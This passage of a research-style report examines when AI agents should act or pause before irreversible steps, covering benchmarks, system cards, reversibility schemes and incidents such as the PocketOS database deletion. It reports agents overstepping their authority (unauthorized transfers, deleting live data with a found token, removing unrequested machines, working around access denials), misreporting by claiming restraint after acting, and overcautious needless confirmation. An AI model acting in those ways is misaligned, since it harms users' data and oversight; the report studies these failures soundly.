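The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 percent of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4 percent. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5 percent of the tasks that called for action and held back correctly in 65.4 percent of the others, while Claude scored 76.5 and 79.0 percent. The averages across all 17 models were 80.6 and 59.1 percent, so the more common error was acting when the model should have held back. Liu and colleagues released these results in July 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought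 out newer models.

In tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, 74 percent of the failures happened after a tool had returned the relevant information. Some models may have overlooked it, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying the transfers was missing. In 2.6 percent of the runs that called for restraint, a model took the action and then told the user that it had held back. GPT-5.1 did this in about a tenth of its runs on tasks that involved changing something.

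A careful agent should hesitate more when a mistake would alter the world than when it would only make a report wrong. But the models held back correctly less often in tasks that involved changing something (58.5 percent) than in tasks that asked only for information (61.8 percent). This comparison is weaker evidence about irreversibility than it looks, because it does not separate permanent changes from the many that are easy to undo.

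One explanation is that developers reward agents for finishing tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that many benchmarks give full marks to an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly and none to an agent that stops to ask. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right therefore earns 0.3 of the marks on average, while asking earns nothing. They call this incentive compliance bias, but they do not show that it caused any particular model's behavior. The results of Liu and colleagues do suggest, however, that restraint is not a by-product of general ability. Models that solved one version of a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly on the other. Newer Claude and Gemini models held back more reliably than their predecessors, whereas the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining.

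### A second record, counted or listed

AgentAbstain changes many kinds of detail, so it is hard to tell which information makes a model stop. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held the request fixed and varied only what a search returned. They used two families of tasks, with 16 templates each. In the first, a user asks for a permanent action on a record, such as canceling Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and there may be two reservations under that name. If two records match equally well, an agent that acts on the one it sees will be wrong about half the time.

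The experiments covered 36 earlier agents and three newer models, with 80 runs for each model and condition. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent acted.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
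| One of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier agents acted far more often after seeing a count of two reservations than after seeing a list of two, though both are equally good evidence that the name fits more than one reservation. Models in the coin experiments also weighted the same tosses differently when they saw a summary instead of a list. In the reservation experiment, the agents could have made one more search to see the second reservation. Those that searched again rarely went on to act, while about three quarters of the rest acted. Because the agents chose whether to search again, this comparison does not prove that doing so made them stop.

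Reasoning for longer seems to help. When Zhao and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second record rose from 8 to 95 percent, and the share in which it acted despite the second record fell from 95 to 3 percent. It still acted in 96 percent of runs when there was only one record. An added instruction to act only within what the user's words authorized cut the earlier agents' rate of acting after a count from 54 to 9 percent, but it also made many of them stop when a single record matched and there was nothing to ask about.

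When a search's count included a second record, the three newer models opened that record every time and then never acted. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer on AgentAbstain, also opened it every time and acted in at most 4 percent of runs. But when the only sign was a note that other reservations might match, Gemini acted in every run, while the newer models usually asked.

When there was a second record but nothing pointed to it, the newer models acted almost as often as they did when there was only one. Better judgment could not have changed this, because if everything an agent can read is the same in both situations, it must act equally often in both under any policy until it asks the user something.

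Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act only if it has seen that each assumption behind the request is true, the user has settled the matter, or the agent discloses its doubt while the action can still be undone. By that standard, the agent should ask every time. An agent that maximizes expected utility would ask less often. Suppose the right cancellation is worth 10, the wrong one is worth −100, and asking a question subtracts 1. If q is the probability that a second reservation exists, acting at once is worth 10 − 55q and asking first is worth 9, so the agent should ask only if q is above about 1.8 percent. Acting on an unmarked search result is therefore reasonable where duplicates are rare, but reckless where common names make them likely.

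Agents can make serious mistakes when a search tool hides duplicates. Zhao and colleagues took 87 tasks from a benchmark that simulates a shop's customer service and gave each customer a namesake with the same zip code. The shop's lookup tool returned only the first match. When that was the namesake, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong person's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newer models did so in about a fifth. A lookup that listed both customers reduced these errors but often led agents to reveal one customer's details to the other. The lookup worked when it asked for a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. Agents then completed 66.5 percent of the tasks, compared with 66.0 percent when there was no namesake, provided the simulated user knew the address and gave it truthfully.

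### When the record contradicts the user

The other family of tasks is close to the folder example. A user says, "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty," but the folder's record shows that it contains one item. Twenty-seven agents reliably acted when such a claim was true. Their average rate of acting fell from 95 percent to 28 percent when a count contradicted the claim, and to 29 percent when the search listed the item itself, so in these tasks a count alone worked about as well as listing the item.

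Much of the agents' caution depended on the user saying the folder was empty. When the user asked for the deletion without saying this, the same agents deleted the folder in about two thirds of runs, despite the item inside. That is not clearly a mistake, since people often delete folders that have something in them. When the user did call the folder empty, the agents could see what the user was assuming, and they checked it. The newer models never acted on a false claim of this kind.

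A false remark had the opposite effect in the reservation tasks. When the user added that there was only one reservation for Sophia Silva, although the search counted two, 18 earlier agents acted in 78 percent of runs, compared with 65 percent without the remark. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check what a user says about the record they are about to change, but believe what the user says about any other record unless they can see it.

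### When the action can be undone

Being able to undo an action is a good reason to hesitate less, and agents do hesitate less when they can. Zhao and colleagues repeated some of the reservation tasks with 13 earlier agents, but changed the tool's description to say that the action could be undone at any time and added a tool that restored the record. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. For instance, when the request first named another record that had no duplicate, four of them acted on the ambiguous one 21 to 44 percentage points more often.

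But the agents seldom told the user what they had assumed. Of the 12 agents that acted after a count of two, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A user who wasn't told would have no reason to check, and could miss the chance to undo a wrong cancellation.

How much this matters can be worked out for the folder. Suppose deletion moves the folder to a bin that the system empties after a month. If somebody needs the folder and learns of the deletion in time, restoring it costs 2 in inconvenience. If nobody notices, the loss is 100 as before. Let d be the probability that somebody who needs the folder finds out in time. At a credence of 0.2 that somebody needs it, deleting is worth

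0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × [d × (−2) + (1 − d) × (−100)] = −12 + 19.6d.

If the agent always reports what it has done and people always read the report, d is 1 and deleting is worth 7.6, compared with 6 for archiving. If d is 0.5, deleting is worth −2.2. Deleting is better than archiving only if d is above about 0.92. Like quasi-option value, the value of being able to undo an action depends on how likely somebody is to find out in time to undo it. An agent that takes a step because it is reversible therefore has to do something to make the reversal likely, and telling the user is usually the easiest way.

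Zhao and colleagues did not run this test on the three newer models, so it is unknown whether those models would disclose their assumptions. The researchers counted an agent as disclosing its assumption if its final message mentioned the other match, which is a fairly generous measure.

### Developers' tests of destructive actions

Developers have started to train models against particular destructive behaviors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt to destroy data when they encountered changes the user had made while the models were working. A request such as "clean the folder" can also lead a model to run a command that permanently erases work.

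OpenAI addressed this by simulating the situation in reinforcement learning. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits during the task, and GPT-5.3-Codex received a reward if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to its command-line tool telling the model to clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. It then built a test of whether models preserve a user's changes and avoid destructive actions. The training teaches the model to leave other people's edits alone, which is a useful rule for one situation, but it does not require the model to estimate how likely it is to be wrong or whether anyone could restore the file.

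OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a wider range of mistakes. The company placed its models in simulated workplaces with email, web browsers and project software, and wrote tasks that could be completed safely but involved ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. OpenAI tested each model with and without that policy. The table gives the percentage of cases with a bad outcome.

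| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Leak of private data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

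Astra did better than its predecessor, Sol, on every line of the table, with or without the policy, except for destructive actions with the policy, where both models scored zero. The written policy made a large difference to Sol, especially for payments, but little difference to Astra, which suggests that Astra had already learned much of what the policy contains. Sol's rate of destructive actions was only 2.9 percent even without the policy, so there was little room to measure improvement, and the fall to zero does not guarantee that such actions will never occur.

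These scores also measure only bad outcomes, so they cannot show whether Astra asks for approval at the right moments. A model that asked before every step would do very well on them but would fail AgentAbstain.

In a separate test, the models met a barrier such as an "access denied" message partway through a task. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI wrote this test after training Astra, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations. But most of the tasks were low-stakes, and when OpenAI simulated using Astra on its staff's coding tasks, Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

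### Acting beyond one's authority

An agent may lack the authority to take an action even if the action is easy to undo. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, which uses 286 tasks based on real incidents to test whether agents stay within what the user has allowed. The researchers ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs.

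The tasks put agents under pressures known to make them overstep, so this is not the rate to expect in everyday use. The comparisons within the study are more useful. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that agents overstepped about as often when direct harm would follow (17.9 percent) as when it would not (20.8 percent). An agent that weighed the consequences should have shown a much larger difference. The result resembles AgentAbstain's finding that models were no more careful when a task involved changing something.

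More reasoning did not consistently help either, unlike in the reservation tasks. SmarterArticles reports that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort in all three harnesses and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, although none of the individual differences was statistically significant. A likely reason for the contrast with the reservation tasks is that a model can work out by reasoning longer that it should open a second record, but not what a user would have permitted if the user never said. It may instead find an argument for going ahead.

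*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* found that ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping than planted malicious instructions did. It also found that asking the user before finishing can help an agent stay within its authority. This supports a reason for deferring that the off-switch game leaves out. In that game, a machine waits because the human knows something about the payoff, but a user's answer can also change what the agent is allowed to do.

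### Classifying actions by reversibility

If models do not reliably account for irreversibility, their designers could label each action and decide in advance which ones need approval. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify |
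| R2 | A further step reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4 | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without approval |

Moving the folder to an archive for a nonrefundable fee would be R2, and deleting it with no backup would be R4. The rule for R1 includes the notice that agents left out in the undo test.

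Waghmare and Sufi assigned a class to 536 tools that agents can use. They labeled 333 as changing nothing and put 115 of the other 203 in class R4. These draft judgments are not very stable. When one of the two reviewed 148 of them with an AI assistant, he agreed with 75 and gave a higher class to 67. Much of the disagreement came from questions that one cannot answer from a tool's name, such as who might see a change before someone reverses it.

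In one experiment, a simulated agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit undid that edit but also erased the colleague's work. A merge could remove only the agent's edit, provided the two edits did not overlap. A reversible action can therefore become irreversible as other people build on its result, so an agent that relies on undoing its actions has a reason to find its mistakes quickly. Whether an action can be undone may also depend on the software. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

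Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see where the rules would have stopped the agent to ask for approval. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the rules would have stopped it 1,904 times. A simpler rule that asks before any change would have stopped it 1,895 times, so the classes did not reduce the number of interruptions. In runs where an attacker had planted instructions, the classes caught more of the harmful actions (29 of 29, compared with 18), but only because they treated visits to web pages as a way for data to leak out. The agent ran without these rules, and Waghmare and Sufi state that they did not test any effect on behavior.

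In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools to classify proposed actions by how reversible they are. The program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exactly reversible step scores close to 1, one whose effects can only be partly repaired scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. The sequence receives the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

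Kang and colleagues tested the program with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting, and fell or stayed about the same in the rest. For the airline, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. In the shop, those two lost more than 0.2. The program changes which actions are carried out without making the model itself more careful. They also caution that task reward does not measure how much harm the program prevented.

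These losses are expected from a rule that considers only whether an action can be undone. A capable agent should make a final purchase that a customer clearly wants, but such a rule blocks it. Earlier research that penalized agents for closing off options had a similar weakness, because the penalties ignored whether the agent was likely to learn anything by waiting. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian instead use a checkpoint, also outside the model, that stops an agent when it lacks a required detail, confirmation of the current state, or explicit approval for a major step. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, the checkpoint blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions and left 75 to 92 percent of the authorized scenarios usable.

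*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the classes to repair work after a user changes her mind partway through a task. The agent goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, and reverses or compensates for what followed. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting over, with less than a tenth of the wasted steps. But Zhai and colleagues did not test whether the agent would postpone an irreversible step because the user was likely to change her mind.

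None of these projects shows that a model chooses more carefully when it knows an action's class. The closest evidence is still the undo test by Zhao and colleagues, in which agents acted less when the tool's description called the action permanent than when it called the action reversible. Agents can therefore take such a label into account, at least when a tool for restoring the record is added or removed to match.

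## Records of deployed agents and developers' rules

Experimenters choose how often an agent faces an irreversible step, so their results cannot show how common such steps are in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this using two kinds of record. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its Claude models. The other came from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, whose sessions the company can follow from start to finish.

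About 0.8 percent of the sampled tool calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. The true chance is probably lower, because some tasks involve many such actions and others none.

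Claude classified the calls itself. Anthropic checked its labels against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading customers' records. If Claude had mislabeled only 1 in 200 reversible actions as irreversible, more than half of the 0.8 percent would be mistakes. Claude also could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether somebody kept a backup elsewhere.

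### When agents stop to ask

In Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Claude sorted the reasons for stopping into groups, of which these were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
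| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Claude stops to ask questions more often on complex tasks, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which the agent plans before acting, may also affect the figures.

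An agent that stopped to ask questions at random could produce the same pattern if complex tasks take more steps. With a 1 percent chance of asking at each step, it would ask at least once in 10 percent of 10-step tasks and 26 percent of 30-step tasks. A better test would be whether the user's answer changed what the agent did next, but the published figures don't include this.

Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. Stepping in works when a mistake unfolds slowly or can be undone,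 but an irreversible action may be finished before anyone can interrupt it.

### The inbox and the lost instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to her explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited memory. The agent lost the instruction and began clearing out old mail. She sent it several messages over four minutes telling it to stop, but it continued.

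Yue's explanation may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find, and that she might have missed one.

If she is right about the compaction, the agent was much like the diner who forgets her spaghetti. It still had the task but had lost the fact that made acting on it wrong, so reasoning more carefully from what remained might not have helped. It could have reread the original request before the first deletion, or stored the instruction where compaction would not affect it. Waiting would have done almost no harm, because the emails were already old. Her messages also gave it a chance to correct the mistake, provided the software passed them to the model while it was working.

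It is less clear how much she lost. HackerNoon's *Your agent doesn't need to be malicious to ruin your day* reports that the agent "bulk-trashed" hundreds of emails and that Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. Many email services keep trashed messages for a while, so she may have been able to recover them, but no statement from her confirms whether she could.

### The PocketOS database

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder gave his account about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit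 of storage at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model explaining its actions afterwards may be constructing a plausible story from the record of what happened.

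The agent could have read the documentation for its request, looked up which systems used the volume, or asked Crane. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee pointed out that the documentation warned of permanent deletion, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through Railway's website.

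Let x be the agent's credence that the volume held live data, L the loss from deleting it in that case, and c the cost of a reliable check. Checking first is better when

x × L > c.

If losing the database was 10,000 times as bad as delaying a routine test job to wait for an answer, the agent should have asked unless the chance of losing it was below 0.01 percent. The agent could not have been that sure, because it was only guessing. Reading the documentation would have delayed the job even less than asking.

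According to Crane, Railway kept PocketOS's ordinary backups in the same volume as its data, so they seemed to have been deleted too, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. His customers spent Saturday handing over cars without booking records. Railway later recovered everything, two days after the deletion according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

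The deletion therefore caused an outage and a lost weekend, but three months of bookings survived. The recovery doesn't make the agent's decision any better, because the documentation called the deletion permanent and the agent had no reason to expect a rescue. Other customers couldn't rely on one either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data with a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery and was told the two cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway had a snapshot of it.

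Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane had created it to manage web addresses and says every Railway token carries full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, from Tom's Hardware, noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement by the time Railway restored the data.

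### The GPT-5.6 deletions

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a comparable case before any customer did. A user inside the company authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the model could not find those names where it looked, it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved changes on one of them might be lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

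This case is the clearest decision of the group because the missing names were direct evidence that something was wrong. The model could have searched elsewhere or asked which machines the user meant. Waiting would have left three unwanted machines running a little longer. The work may have had no other copy, since the changes were not yet in the project's saved history. The description comes from an automated monitor's summary, but it is more credible than most reports because the developer chose to publish it about its own model.

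*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) collects three accounts from users who reported losing data after the model's release in July. Joey Kudish said the model finished his task correctly, then began a cleanup he had not requested and deleted files from his home directory, where a user's personal files are kept. He had backups. Matt Shumer said it deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and Bruno Lemos said it cleared the tables of a live database. These are the users' own accounts, and screenshots support two of them.

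OpenAI investigated what it called a handful of such reports. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that most often the user had given the model full access with no sandbox (a barrier that limits which files it can access) and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to change the setting that stores the home directory's location to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

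Calculating the value of waiting would probably not have prevented this. The model apparently thought the folder was a temporary one that nobody needed, so it would have seen little to gain by asking. It needed a habit of printing the exact location before deleting anything, which takes a fraction of a second and does not depend on the model feeling unsure. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since made Codex, its coding agent, verify the target of a deletion before carrying it out.

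### Incidents without a denominator

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's view that such deletions are extremely rare, but OpenAI's statement doesn't give the number of sessions. Some users who lose files never report it, and cases where an agent paused at the right moment don't make the news. Public incidents also leave out the opposite error, asking an unnecessary question, because people don't report it.

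Incident databases have the same gaps because they draw on press reports. The AI Incident Database lists the PocketOS case with the word "reportedly". A program generated OECD's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) from news articles. The entry describes incidents affecting users globally, while OpenAI had spoken of a handful. Press accounts can also get basic facts wrong. For example, Mallett's article incorrectly states that Anthropic operates Cursor.

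Developers can estimate failure rates better from their own records, because they can count all the sessions as well as the failures. OpenAI monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, than GPT-5.5 did, though OpenAI describes the rate as low. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user posting as lasertiger blames a later model, GPT-6 Sol, for more than $10,000 of damage, but this is one person's unconfirmed account.

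### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, describes how the model should behave. Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to avoid the delay, such as leaving a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. But Claude should take special care before a potentially destructive action, because a pause is usually most likely to be worthwhile then. Anthropic also warns that when Claude meets an obstacle, such as a refused permission, it should distrust any convenient conclusion that a safeguard does not apply.

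OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Under the 2025 editions, the model should weigh the stakes of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user a question. It should usually attempt the task and mention what it was unsure of, unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. When its actions have side effects, it should prefer less disruptive methods that are easier to undo. If it is unsure whether the user would want an effect that could be severe or irreversible, it should ask first.

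Both companies therefore want the model to decide whether to ask by roughly weighing the value of the information, and to ask more readily when a mistake would be permanent. Neither document gives numbers for this calculation.

The rules for particular products are stricter. In March 2026, OpenAI's documentation for Codex required the user's approval for every call to an outside tool that its maker had marked as destructive. This rule depends on the label rather than the model's judgment, so it would not have covered the PocketOS agent's plain web request, which carries no such label. In one of its standard settings, Codex also asks before editing files outside the project folder or running any command that needs network access. The network rule would have stopped a request like the one to Railway. The file rule is the kind of protection that users give up when they grant full access.

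OpenAI also tries to prevent its models from asking too much. It gave earlier models cautious instructions to stop them from overwriting users' work. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting work without those instructions, so that the model could work more independently. In one of its new test environments, an unnecessary request for confirmation counts as avoiding the task. In the same document, OpenAI attributes much of the model's overreach to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

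### A fixed rule or a case-by-case calculation

The main advantage of a fixed rule is that it still works when the agent's estimate is wrong. Suppose the folder agent estimates a 0.5 percent chance that somebody needs the folder, and it can get a fully reliable reply by waiting a day. The calculation favors deleting at once. The table compares following the calculation with a rule of always asking before a deletion.

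| True probability of need | Delete now | Always ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, as the agent thinks | 9.45 | 8.98 |
| 5% | 4.50 | 8.80 |

The rule loses 0.47 if the agent's estimate is right and gains 4.30 if the true figure is 5 percent. It is better on average if more than about one in ten of the agent's 0.5 percent estimates should have been 5 percent. In the experiments, estimation was often the weak point. An agent that deletes a home directory because it takes it for a temporary folder has made a far larger error than estimating 0.5 percent when the true figure is 5 percent.

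A rule also leaves the agent less room to talk itself into going ahead, and users can know in advance what the agent will do. But a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. The instructions that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards forbade destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program that stores versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so an agent that applied the rule literally could have deleted the volume. An agent that compared the possible loss with the delay would have stopped.

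Broader rules create a different problem by requiring too many approvals. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, a user who must approve every action will review 125 of them for each irreversible one. People tire of this, and a user who then turns off all approvals is less safe than one who is asked only about the important actions. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from fewer such requirements, but its figures on experienced users fit the argument.

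A rule of always waiting can also cause harm through delay, as with the disk that might fill up overnight. A calculation can account for this. So can a rule with an exception for emergencies, but then the agent has to judge what counts as an emergency.

Developers can combine rules with the agent's own estimates. A rule can require a quick check before every deletion, such as confirming the exact target, and require approval when the action is irreversible and the user has not asked for it. The agent can then use its estimates to decide what else to investigate and which questions to ask. Under this arrangement, a bad estimate leads to an unnecessary question or a poor plan more often than to a lost database.

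Crane thinks that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the systems it acts on should enforce the limits. Railway has moved in that direction. Abdelwahab reports that it now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion requested through its programming interface, and that the deletion can be undone until then. As with the bin in the folder example, the delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering his loss, so under the new policy he could have recovered his database that afternoon.
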